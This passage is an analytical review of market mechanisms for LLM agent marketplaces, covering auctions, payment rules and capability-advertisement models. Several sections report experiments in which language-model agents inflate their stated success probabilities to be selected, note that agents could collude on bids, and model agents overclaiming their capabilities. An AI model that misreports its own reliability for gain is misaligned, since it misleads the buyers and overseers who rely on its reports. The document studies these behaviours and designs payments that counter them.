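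None of the rules worked well with only one bidder per step. In a simulated chain of translation jobs, a lone bidder under the first-price rule could offer almost nothing, so the agent before it earned too little to cover its costs and went bankrupt. Its exit left earlier steps with a single serious buyer, and the whole chain failed. The credit-conserving rule led to the same result, while the second-price rule needed a subsidy of $0.88 at one step of a task worth $1. Mirror descent and PPO worked with two bidders per step whose costs differed slightly, but two other bidding methods needed four. Agents left one after another, as in unravelling, but the cause was a lack of competition, since buyers had no trouble telling good agents from bad ones.

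### Accuracy and cost

SALE solved 3.5 percentage points more of the search tasks and 2.7 points more of the coding tasks than the largest model alone, or about 12 more search tasks and 11 more coding tasks. It also gave that model 52% less work and cut the average price per token by 35%. Bidding used less than 1% of the tokens. Alazraki and colleagues found both gains statistically significant, but their tests treat the largest model's score as exact and don't account for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains.

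Alazraki and colleagues also report that SALE beat four existing routers, three of which choose an agent from the task description. The routers had only the same 68 search and 88 coding tasks to learn from. One estimates an agent's chances from the 50 most similar past tasks, which for search was most of its training set. All 68 search tasks came from one collection of short factual questions, which supplied only about a tenth of the search test. The comparison shows that SALE needs little training data, but it doesn't settle whether plans are a better guide than task descriptions when a router has a long record to learn from.

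SALE still missed large savings. The smallest model could have solved 61% of the search tasks that SALE assigned to the largest. With perfect choices, SALE would have solved 77.9% of search tasks and 68.4% of coding tasks.

IEMAS saves money mainly by keeping a conversation with the same agent. On CoQA, a set of multi-turn conversations, 80.2% of the stored computation was reusable, compared with 53.1% for the next-best router. The 35% cost cut in the abstract is roughly the saving on CoQA against a router that cost 10.5 units. Against another router, which cost 9.5, the saving was 27%, and on a second dataset one router was slightly cheaper than IEMAS. The comparison covers cost, delay and reuse but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the more capable agents got the work.

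Gemp and colleagues compared their auction with single Gemini models that searched for evidence and answered on their own. Every agent in the auction ran on the smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph.

| System | News Market success | Cost per task | HotpotQA success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite alone | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
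| Auction with mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

On News Market, the auction performed almost as well as the larger model at about a tenth of its cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched Flash-Lite working alone and cost eight times as much. The assessor accounted for about 94% of that cost.

The assessor may also explain much of the success on News Market. It is prompted to favour publishers while facts are missing and the sales agent once they are available, so its scores already largely indicate which agent should take each step. Comparing the auction with a router that gives each step to the highest-scoring agent would show how much the learned bids add. In MarketBench, a central router with the same models did about as well as the auction.

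The mathematics test is a closer comparison. Agents bid to check or revise a solution, and a submitter bids to stop and hand it in. The auction solved 74.8% of problems with 0.28 revisions per problem, while a language model prompted to decide when to revise solved 72.6% with 0.24. But the auction also used an assessor, so the bids may not account for all of the 2.2-point difference.

### Bidders that exaggerate on purpose

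Alazraki and colleagues didn't test deliberate exaggeration. Their agents earn nothing from winning, although the rewriting prompt asks for a "winning plan". A strategic juror could underrate its rivals as well as overrate itself, because it scores their plans too. In the earlier example, W could give its own plan an honest 3 and S's plan a 0. The average for S would fall from 4 to 3, and W would win by 2.9 to 2.3.

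Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work. An agent in their first-price auction pays what it bids, so bidding above a step's value loses money. Two agents that agreed to bid low could still leave the agents before them with too little income, as a lone bidder does.

Only Liu and colleagues tested dishonest bidders. They simulated honest, aggressive, conservative and random bidding for 100 rounds, and the honest bidders earned the most. They attribute the others' lower profits to penalties for "performance deviations", but the published payment rule contains no such penalty. The bidders also followed fixed scripts, whereas an agent that looked for a profitable lie, such as overstating its costs, might have found one.

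## Agents that inflate their reports to be selected, and payments that remove the gain

The agents in the Agora and SALE experiments earned nothing by winning, so they had little reason to exaggerate on purpose. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment in which agents could gain from exaggerating. The researchers held each agent's evidence fixed, changed only what it could gain from a high report, and measured how much the report changed. They then tried two payment rules designed to make honest reporting the most profitable choice.

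### The same evidence with a different payoff

The experiment used 200 queries from AgentWebBench, a benchmark in which agents search the web for relevant documents. Six agents worked on each query, two running on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent stated the probability that its findings were relevant, and the two that reported the highest probabilities were selected.

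The researchers held each agent's findings, evidence and initial estimate fixed, then asked the same model for a final report under three payoffs. In the neutral condition, the report did not affect the payoff. In the second, the agent earned a benefit if its report got it selected. The third kept this benefit and added a reward for accuracy based on the Brier score.

| Payoff | Average change from neutral | Average distance from initial estimate | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
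|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Benefit for winning a place | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit plus Brier reward | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

Asking a model twice changes its answer even when it has nothing to gain. The neutral reports differed from the initial estimates by an average of 0.185 in either direction. The researchers measured inflation against these neutral reports, so the increase of 0.218 (95% interval 0.196 to 0.249) doesn't come from the repetition and is good evidence of strategic inflation. However, the researchers told the models the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent in an ordinary market would notice such an incentive without being told.

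The 95.8% crossing rate must count agents whose new report would have beaten a fixed cutoff, because only two of the six agents can win a place. It therefore does not measure how often places went to the wrong agents. As with honest errors, inflation changes who wins only if some agents inflate more than others, and the published results of this test cover only the reports.

### Why a reward for accuracy isn't enough

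A scoring rule pays an agent an amount that depends on its report r and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rule is strictly proper if reporting its true belief q gives the agent a higher expected payment than any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper, as the first section showed. The researchers turned it into a reward, S = 1 − (r − y)². An honest agent's expected reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which is at least 0.75. Inflating the report by d lowers the expected reward by d², or by ηd² if the reward has a weight of η.

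That loss may be too small to deter inflation if the report also decides who is selected. Suppose that being selected is worth b to an agent, and that it would lose if it reported q but win if it reported q + d. Inflating then changes its expected payoff by b − ηd², so the agent gains whenever d < √(b/η). A small exaggeration can win the whole benefit for a tiny penalty. With η = 1 and b = 0.05, any inflation that is enough to win raises the agent's expected payoff if it is below √0.05, or about 0.22.

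A larger weight η reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. If winning is worth 1, η has to exceed 100 to deter an agent that is 0.1 below the cutoff, and 10,000 to deter one that is 0.01 below it.

In the experiment, b and η were both 1, so the penalty for inflating could never exceed the benefit of winning. Every agent that could cross the cutoff would have gained by doing so, but only 51.6% did. The Brier reward made the models more cautious without making honesty their best choice, so a model that was better at working out its payoffs would have inflated more often.

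In a sealed auction, agents don't know the cutoff they must beat to win. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, inflating a report by d raises the chance of winning by d, and an agent that values winning at b gains bd − ηd² on average. The gain is largest at d = b/(2η). With η = 1, an agent that values winning at 0.2 adds 0.10 to its report, and one that values winning at 0.6 adds 0.30. The second agent can then beat the first even if the first is up to 0.20 better.

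### Two payments that remove the gain

Compensated proper scoring, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011 for experts who advise decision makers, takes back the benefit of winning. The platform pays each agent

−G + (z/ε) × ηS(r, y).

The first term cancels G, the benefit the agent received from being selected, and the second is the Brier reward. The platform checks each agent's work with probability ε, and z is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by ε keeps the average reward the same as if the platform checked every time. If ε is 0.3, for example, an agent receives its reward divided by 0.3 in three cases out of ten and nothing in the others. Since G cancels, only the Brier reward depends on the report, and the agent does best by reporting its belief.

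Audited pivot scoring, the researchers' own design, adds two terms:

−G − pivot charge + (z/ε) × [xy + ηS(r, y)].

Here x is the value of the place the agent wins, or zero if it wins none. The term xy credits a winner when a check finds that its work succeeded. The pivot charge is the loss that the agent's presence causes the other agents, calculated from their reports, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment in IEMAS. With one place worth 1, the winner pays the highest report among its rivals and the losers pay nothing, as in a second-price auction in which the bids are probabilities.

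Suppose three agents compete for that one place and believe their chances of success are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If all three report these honestly, the first agent wins. The second agent could win instead by reporting 0.9.

| Payment rule | Second agent's average gain from reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Benefit for winning | b |
| Benefit plus Brier reward | b − 0.09η |
| Compensated proper scoring | −0.09η |
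| Audited pivot scoring | −0.2 − 0.09η |

Under audited pivot scoring, the second agent would expect a credit of 0.6 for its work but pay a charge of 0.8, an expected loss of 0.2. If the beliefs are correct, the buyer would lose the same amount on average by getting a 60% chance of success instead of 80%.

The additional penalty matters most when agents are close together. If η is 1 and an agent 0.01 below the leader inflates its report just enough to win, it loses about 0.0001 under compensated proper scoring and 0.0101 under audited pivot scoring. A small miscalculation could more easily cause the agent to miss the first loss than the second.

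Even without the Brier reward, the pivot charge and the credit for success would give no agent a reason to displace a better one. But the first agent would win and pay 0.6 whether it reported 0.65 or 0.99, so the buyer wouldn't learn how likely the work was to succeed. In the researchers' simulations without the Brier reward, the range of equally profitable reports was 0.459 wide on average.

The pivot charge also makes one kind of collusion profitable. If the second agent lowers its report from 0.6 to 0.5, the first agent pays 0.1 less and the second loses only 0.01η, so the two could share the difference. Compensated proper scoring avoids this because, once the benefit cancels, no agent's payment depends on another's report. The researchers leave collusion to future work.

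### Agents with a payoff calculator

The researchers tested both rules on the same language models, but gave each agent a tool that listed the expected payoff from every permitted report. The tool did not mark the best report, and the model made the final choice. The agents could also see their rivals' reports, which they could not do in a sealed auction.

| Payment rule | Average distance from belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest beliefs | Chose a report with the highest payoff |
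|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit plus Brier reward | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

The calculator seems to have helped agents exploit the plain Brier reward, since 75.3% crossed the cutoff with the tool and 51.6% without it. The prompts also differed, so the tool may not explain the whole increase. No query ended with the same two agents in the same order as honest reports would have given, because one agent that enters the top two by inflating its report is enough to change the selection.

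Both compensated rules removed nearly all the inflation. Compensated proper scoring matched the honest selection 7 percentage points more often than audited pivot scoring (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5), perhaps because its payoffs are simpler. Fewer agents crossed the cutoff under the latter, but very few did under either rule.

Reports under audited pivot scoring also had a slightly better Brier score, 0.403 compared with 0.412. This isn't evidence that the reports were more honest, because the agents' original beliefs scored 0.414 and the reports became more accurate by departing from them.

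These results show that models can follow the rules when a tool calculates the payoffs for them. The researchers didn't test either compensated rule without the tool.

### What inflation does to the selection

To measure how strategic reports affect which work is selected, the researchers replaced the models' choices with a program that always picked the report with the highest expected payoff. They scored each selection with NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of a list of five.

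Selecting agents by their honest beliefs gave a score of 0.453. The score fell to 0.274 when agents earned only the benefit of winning, and to 0.328 when the Brier reward was added. Both compensated rules restored it to within 0.001 of 0.453. In a second test, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and the platform forwarded the two diagnoses with the highest reports. The success rate was 50.0% with only the benefit of winning, 62.7% with the Brier reward added, and 90.7% with either compensated rule.

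The simulation probably exaggerates how often these misawards would occur, because each simulated agent assumed that its rivals would be honest. With the plain Brier reward, every agent below the cutoff therefore reported slightly more than the second-ranked agent, which stayed honest because it expected to win. Real agents could anticipate one another's inflation. The researchers also didn't compare these results with a simple alternative, such as always using one model, so the tests don't show that the market underperforms.

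The agents with the most accurate beliefs had the most reason to inflate their reports. DeepSeek's beliefs had a Brier score of 0.138, compared with 0.575 for Qwen3-8B and 0.528 for Qwen3-4B. With the plain Brier reward, the program moved DeepSeek's reports by 0.668 on average, but the Qwen models' reports by only about 0.2. DeepSeek's realistic estimates probably left it far below a cutoff set by overconfident rivals. When some agents are honestly overconfident, others can therefore have a reason to inflate their reports strategically.

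### Errors in the payments

Both compensated rules depend on the platform knowing exactly what winning is worth. Suppose it is worth 1 but the platform takes back only 0.95. The remaining 0.05 makes inflation of up to 0.22 profitable under compensated proper scoring. Under audited pivot scoring with one place, an agent that is δ below the leader gains only if δ + δ² is less than 0.05, which limits profitable inflation to about 0.048. If the platform takes back too much, agents have a reason to underreport to avoid winning.

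In the simulations, a 5% error in estimating the benefit of being selected cut the share of selections that matched those made under honest reporting from 100% to about 15% for compensated proper scoring and 46.5% for audited pivot scoring. An operator could hardly estimate the value of a real job this precisely if winning it also brought future customers or access to a client's data.

Agents can also miscalculate their payoffs. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the calculations, 18.6% of reports changed the selection under compensated proper scoring and 11.2% did under audited pivot scoring. The NDCG@5 scores fell to 0.299 and 0.356 respectively, which put compensated proper scoring below the 0.328 from the plain Brier reward with exact calculations. Making the Brier reward about eight times larger brought compensated proper scoring level with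 audited pivot scoring, but it increased the platform's reward payments by the same factor.

Audited pivot scoring did not have this advantage with the language models that had the calculator. These models matched the honest selection more often under compensated proper scoring, so their mistakes evidently differed from random noise.

Auditing less work makes the payments more variable. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full audits in the web-search test and 30 times as high in the database test. More than half of the tasks had no audit, as expected, because the chance that none of the six agents is audited is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

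### Losers' work, risk and mistaken beliefs

The audits have to include losing agents. If only winners could earn the Brier reward, which is worth at least 0.75η on average to an honest agent, agents would again gain from winning. Checking losers was easy in the experiments because all six agents had finished their work before the selection. In a market where agents bid before starting, the buyer would have to pay some losers to do the task as well. With six bidders, one winner and an audit rate of 30%, this would average 1.5 extra attempts per task.

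The rewards also cost money. Six honest agents would together earn at least 4.5η on every task. A fixed entry fee could recover some of that money without changing the agents' best reports, but a high fee would drive agents away. The researchers don't address how the platform would balance its budget.

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that agents care only about their average payoff from the current task. But Barkan and colleagues found that every model in their contracting experiment was risk-averse. A risk-averse agent may move its report towards 50%, because this reduces the difference between its payoffs for success and failure. Rare audits with large payments add to the risk.

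Neither payment rule corrects a mistaken belief. Under audited pivot scoring, agents A and B from the first section would sincerely report 75% and 90%, and B would win although it completes only 60% of tasks. Apart from the Brier reward, B expects to gain 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 per task but loses 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 on average, much like the overconfident winner in Chen and colleagues' auction.

In the web-search test, the agents' beliefs had a Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that an agent would get by stating 50% every time. Having the agents revise their beliefs together improved the Brier score to 0.198, but selecting agents by the revised beliefs lowered the NDCG@5 score from 0.453 to 0.364. The agents' probabilities had become more realistic but less useful for deciding whose documents to use. Applying audited pivot scoring to the revised beliefs gave the same NDCG@5 score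 of 0.364, which is expected because the rule only ensures that agents report their beliefs honestly.

### Do changing prompts break truthful payments?

Guo (2026), in the University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments fail for language-model agents because the agents' preferences depend on the prompt, but the proof contains a sign error. If the claim were right, it would also cast doubt on the pivot charge.

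Guo considers an agent that prefers outcome a to outcome a′ under its current prompt but would prefer a′ under another prompt. Let D be how much more the agent values a than a′ under its current prompt, and let α be how much more the other agents together value a than a′. The auction chooses a if the agent reports honestly, but chooses a′ if the agent reports the values it would have under the other prompt.

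The agent loses D because it gets an outcome it likes less. Its charge should also rise by α, because the others are now worse off by that amount. The false report therefore lowers its payoff by D + α. This can't be negative, because D + α is the total value of a minus the total value of a′, and the auction chose a as the outcome with the highest total value.

Guo defines the charge as the others' total value with the agent present minus their total without it, which is the correct charge with its sign reversed. The agent then appears to pay α less after the false report and to gain α − D by lying.

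Suppose a prize is worth 3 to an agent under its current prompt and 8 under another, and a rival bids 5. If the agent honestly reports 3, it loses the auction and gains nothing. If it reports 8, it wins but pays 5 for something worth 3, so it loses 2. With Guo's sign error, the agent would receive 5 instead of paying it, and would gain 8 by lying.

The proof therefore doesn't support the theorem. While the prompt stays fixed, the agent has one set of values and the standard argument for honesty applies. Prompt dependence causes a different problem. Payments can only reward an agent for reporting the belief it has when it answers, and they can't determine which of two sincere answers is closer to the truth. In the neutral condition, reports moved by 0.185 on average with no change in evidence or incentive.

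### Do models follow truthful payment rules?

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. In these mechanisms, whenever an agent could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. A model may not recognize that honesty is to its advantage, which is a better reason for this advice than the faulty theorem.

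Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this with three bidders in second-price auctions. Each bidder had a private value between $0 and $49 for the prize. Its best strategy was to bid exactly that value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. They compared sealed bids with an ascending clock, an obviously strategy-proof format in which the price rises in steps and each bidder decides whether to stay in.

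| Model | Average error, sealed bid | Average error, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, bid too little on average. Bidding below one's value, or shading, makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o seems to have used the same approach in both auction types. It stated an intention to shade in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions and 68% for second-price auctions.

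Shading can cause misawards when some agents shade more than others. At the average errors in the table, a Gemma agent that values a prize at $30 would bid $24.70 and lose to a Claude agent that values it at $26 and bids $25.50.

Better explanations reduced the models' errors in sealed bids. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay", the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. Asking the models to predict what their rivals would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. The two improvements were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but not after a correction for all 20 changes tested.

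The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. After the models read that the bid doesn't set the price, their bids improved, but none of their 600 plans repeated this point. An instruction to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but didn't detectably improve the bids. Asking agents to explain their strategy is therefore not enough for a platform to tell whether they will follow a payment rule.

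Newer models did much better under the standard rules, with an average error of $0.03 across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule to describe a "price to win" set by the other bids, the average error rose to $8.70 for Sonnet 5 and $2.20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, Sonnet 5 derived the optimal bid for a first-price auction, which is two-thirds of the bidder's value when there are three bidders. Since the average value was $24.50, this mistake would lower a typical bid by about $8.

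Audited pivot scoring could be misread in similar ways, because it resembles a second-price auction but has a more complicated payment. A platform could try to avoid this by using a clock format, raising the pivot charge in steps and asking each agent whether it wants to stay in. However, the bidders in these auctions knew exactly what the prize was worth to them. An agent bidding for a task would have to estimate its own chance of success and leave when the charge reached that estimate, so an overconfident agent would stay in too long.

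## A model in which unverified claims drive out reliable agents

In most of the auctions above, the agents and their abilities stayed the same throughout. In an open market, an operator can withdraw a reliable agent or switch it to a cheaper model if reliability isn't profitable. The theory of how this unravels a market comes from a 1970 model of used-car sales.

### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why a nearly new car sells for so much less than a new one. An owner soon learns whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who tend to keep them.

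In a second version of the model, the whole market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would change hands, for an average gain of 0.5. If buyers can't see quality and the price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price drops to 0.75, the average quality falls to 0.375 and the average value to a buyer falls to about 0.56. At any price p up to 2, the average quality is p/2 and the average value to a buyer is 0.75p, so no price leads to a sale.

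The market collapses completely because buyers value the cars only 50% more than owners do. If buyers valued each car at 2.5 times its worth to its owner, every owner would sell at a price of 2 and the average car would be worth 2.5 to buyers, so the market would survive even though quality is hidden.

Akerlof describes several institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, a brand name lets customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, and a licence certifies a minimum level of skill.

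### Capability listings as a lemons market

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, applies this argument to the listings in which agents advertise their skills. In the opening example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarize the indemnification clauses of a contract. The second agent lists this skill but runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose without reliably tracking which party indemnifies which. It returns a tidy but wrong summary, and no error message alerts the planner, a failure Mittal calls "confident-wrong." Hiring several agents and taking a majority vote may not help much, because agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

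The model has two types of agent. Type H succeeds with probability r_H and type L with a lower probability r_L. Each agent knows its own type, but buyers see only what it advertises. The trust price B(ρ) is what an agent gains, in fees or extra work, when buyers believe that its chance of success is ρ. It rises with ρ. The gain from overclaiming is what a type L agent would earn by passing for type H:

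g = B(r_H) − B(r_L).

Mittal's simulation uses r_H = 0.92 and r_L = 0.55, with a trust price equal to the perceived chance of success, so g = 0.37. The examples below use the same numbers.

### Why free claims carry no information

Suppose that making a claim costs nothing and nobody checks it. If buyers trusted agents that claimed 95% more than agents that claimed 60%, any agent claiming 60% could earn more by claiming 95%. The weaker claim would disappear. A stable outcome is therefore possible only if every claim that agents actually make earns the same trust. Buyers then learn nothing from the claims and expect the average reliability of the agents on offer. If a share λ of agents is type H, that average is

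λ r_H + (1 − λ) r_L.

When half the agents are reliable, every agent earns a trust price of 0.735. Type H agents get 0.185 less than they would if buyers could tell the two types apart, and type L agents get 0.185 more.

This is Mittal's first theorem. It assumes that agents choose whichever claim pays best. That is plausible, because most agents in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* raised their reports once they could gain from doing so. The theorem also assumes that a false claim has no consequences, so it doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' auction, in which a winner that fails has to pay.

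### Why investment stops

Suppose an operator can turn a type L agent into type H by paying κ, perhaps for a stronger model or more careful testing. One agent among many has almost no effect on the average, so it earns 0.735 whether or not its operator pays. If κ is 0.10, an operator who invests keeps only 0.635. Every operator faces the same choice, so none invests, and both the average reliability and the trust price fall to 0.55. If all had invested, each would have kept 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82.

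In the model, this happens for any κ above zero. The result depends on agents earning the same whether or not their work succeeds. If a buyer could check the finished work and paid 1 for each success and nothing for a failure, investing would raise an agent's income by 0.37 per job, and nobody would need to believe its claims. This payment rule is a form of Akerlof's guarantee. It wouldn't help the planner in the contract example, which couldn't detect that the summary was wrong.

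The model also leaves out other reasons to be reliable. For example, a company that improves its agent for its own staff may offer the better version to outside buyers at no extra cost.

### When reliable agents leave

Reliable agents may also leave the market, but only if they can earn more elsewhere. Let u_H be what a type H agent could earn elsewhere, for instance from a customer that already knows its work. When half the agents are reliable, the market pays 0.735, so type H agents stay if u_H is 0.70 and leave if it is 0.80. After they leave, buyers expect 0.55 from each remaining agent. The market continues if type L agents can't earn more than 0.55 elsewhere, and otherwise closes.

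Exit can also have a tipping point. With u_H at 0.70, type H agents stay only if they make up at least (0.70 − 0.55)/0.37 = 41% of the market. If another shock pushes their share below that, the rest leave too. None would have a reason to return alone, because a lone type H agent would earn 0.55.

If agents have many levels of reliability instead of two, the best may leave first, which lowers the average reliability and drives out the next best, as with Akerlof's cars. Whether this process stops depends on what each group can earn elsewhere. The market in Mittal's model may therefore unravel as agents leave, but investment is certain to end under the model's assumptions.

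### Verified capability signals

Economists have proposed two kinds of remedy for hidden quality. In signalling, the better-informed side does something that a low-quality seller would not find worth copying. In screening, the less-informed side sets a test or offers a choice that sorts the sellers. Mittal combines both with reputation in a "Trust Layer", which would sit above existing agent protocols and require no changes to the models.

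The first component is a more detailed listing, or descriptor. An agent might state that it summarizes indemnification clauses correctly about 91% of the time on a named benchmark, and give the benchmark's size and date. It would add that accuracy falls on inputs longer than about 8,000 tokens, that the figure applies to version 3.2 of the underlying system, and that the claim expires in 30 days. Mittal considers the evidence the most important part, because an unreliable agent can claim 91% but can't easily produce a reproducible test result to support it.

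A buyer can also set a challenge, which is a task whose answer it already knows. According to Mittal, screening takes at most one extra call for each new pairing of agent and task. One call does little to screen out the simulation's type L agents, which pass 55% of the time. If half the agents are type H, an agent that passes has a 63% chance of being type H. If the buyer instead sets ten tasks and requires at least eight correct answers, a type H agent passes 96% of the time and a type L agent 10%. An agent that passes then has a 91% chance of being type H, but the test requires ten tasks' worth of work.

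Attestation spreads this cost over many buyers. An independent party tests the agent and signs the result, which the agent shows to each buyer. Mittal wants the attester to act as a notary rather than a judge, publishing the benchmark, the random seed and a transcript so others can repeat the test. A public log would record every attestation, much as Certificate Transparency records the certificates that identify websites.

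Finally, the evidence has to expire when an agent changes, so a new version would need new tests. If an operator replaces the model without announcing it, however, only new results can reveal the change. Suppose a buyer hides five challenge tasks among an agent's regular work and investigates if it fails two or more. The buyer would catch a fall in the agent's success rate from 92% to 55% about 74% of the time, and would needlessly investigate an agent still at 92% about 5% of the time.

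### When proof separates the two types

Let c_H be what it costs a type H agent to obtain a credential, such as an attestation, and let c be the extra cost for a type L agent. Suppose buyers treat agents with the credential as type H and all others as type L. A type H agent will get the credential if

B(r_H) − c_H ≥ B(r_L), which is the same as c_H ≤ g.

A type L agent will stay away if

B(r_L) > B(r_H) − c_H − c, which is the same as c > g − c_H.

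A credential separates reliable agents from unreliable ones when it is easy enough for reliable agents to obtain and too hard for unreliable agents to fake.

| c_H | c | Type H gains from credential | Type L gains from credential | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 | Type H only |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 | Both |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.33 | Neither |

Separation also restores operators' incentive to invest. An operator that pays κ and obtains the credential keeps B(r_H) − c_H − κ, which is at least B(r_L) if κ ≤ g − c_H. With c_H at 0.10, investing is worthwhile if κ is at most 0.27.

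The conditions make separation possible but don't guarantee it. If buyers ignore the credential, no agent will pay for it. Mittal argues that this outcome can't last when c > g − c_H, because only type H agents could profit from the credential and buyers should infer that anyone holding it is type H. But this argument fails if buyers already trust agents without the credential. Suppose 90% of agents are type H and c_H is 0.10. An agent without the credential earns 0.883, while one with it keeps at most 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82, so even a type H agent has no reason to get it. The credential is worth its cost only when the share of type H agents is below 1 − c_H/g, or 73%. Operators may therefore stop investing while quality still looks high, and start to buy credentials only after it has fallen.

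### The simulation and the five-step chain

Mittal illustrated the theorems with a small simulation. Each provider repeatedly decided whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise, choosing what paid best given the current state of the market. Investment costs varied between providers, half of whom had invested at the start. The results are averages over 24 random seeds.

Without verification, the share of providers investing fell to nearly zero within a few rounds, and the work buyers received succeeded 55% of the time. With verification and c set at 1.5 times g, 58% of providers invested and buyers' success rate stayed near 92%. The other 42% remained unreliable, but buyers could identify and avoid them. When Mittal raised c past g, the share of providers that overclaimed fell from a majority to almost none, and buyers' success rate rose from about 65% to 92%.

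These results follow from the assumptions. The simulation used no language model, and its program assigned each provider's reliability and could always check whether an answer was correct. The 58% is the share of providers whose assumed investment cost was below g − c_H, so different costs would give a different share. For example, if those costs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.60 and c_H were 0.02, the share would be 0.35/0.60 = 58%. Using 24 seeds reduces random variation in the output but doesn't make the assumptions more realistic. Experiments with language-model traders and human buyers provide more direct evidence.

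Mittal also calculates how often a job succeeds when agents pass work along a chain. If five agents in a row each succeed 55% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole job succeeds 0.55⁵ ≈ 5% of the time. With verification, each agent succeeds 92% of the time and a check after each step catches half the errors. This cuts the error rate per step from 8% to 4%, so the whole job succeeds 0.96⁵ ≈ 81.5% of the time.

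This comparison changes both the agents and the checking. The table shows the effect of each.

| Success rate of each agent | Chain of five, no checks | Chain of five, half of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| 92% | 65.9% | 81.5% |

Choosing better agents accounts for most of the improvement. The calculation also treats every error a check catches as corrected at no cost, although in practice someone has to redo the work.

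If each of five steps has a 4% error rate, the chance of at least one error can't exceed 20%, so the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time even if the errors are related. Related errors are a bigger problem for the checks, because a checker that runs on a model similar to the agent's may miss the same errors the agent does and catch far fewer than half.

### Agents that believe their own claims

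Mittal describes overclaiming by language models as "a faithful report of a wrong self-belief", but the theorems assume that every agent knows its own type. A type L agent that believes it is type H expects the credential to cost only c_H, so it applies however large c is.

Mittal suggests a stake as an optional addition. An agent deposits money against its claim and loses it when a check confirms a failure. If the stake is 1 per job and buyers check every result, claiming to be type H is worth the following to each agent.

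| Agent | Expected gain per job | Actual gain per job | Makes the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type H, knows it | 0.37 − 0.08 = 0.29 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Type L, knows it | 0.37 − 0.45 = −0.08 | −0.08 | No |
| Type L, believes it is type H | 0.29 | −0.08 | Yes |
| Type H, believes it is type L | −0.08 | 0.29 | No |

Like the truthful payment rules above, the stake deters dishonesty but not sincere overconfidence. It also discourages a reliable agent that underrates itself, as several models did in MarketBench.

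A challenge works better against sincere overconfidence because the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The overconfident agent takes the ten-task test expecting to pass and fails 90% of the time. The test protects the buyer by revealing the agent's ability, whereas in Mittal's theorem the cost of the credential keeps unreliable agents from applying. Failing also gives the operator a reason to invest, which it lacked while it thought its agent was already reliable.

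### Captured attesters, new identities and untestable tasks

An attester that accepts money from the agents it tests may certify unreliable ones. Mittal suggests that attesters post a bond, which they lose if someone repeats the test and finds that they inflated the result. Buyers could also compare several attesters and distrust those whose predictions prove too high. Buyers would soon notice a large exaggeration. If an attester certifies a 92% success rate and the real rate is 55%, a buyer would see about 4.5 failures in ten jobs instead of 0.8. But if the real rate is 85%, a buyer would need more than 100 jobs to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

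Mittal acknowledges that repeating the test wouldn't expose an attester that chose unusually easy tasks. A buyer that trusts no attester can still run its own challenges, at a higher cost. Akerlof was similarly concerned that institutions that vouch for quality can become concentrations of power.

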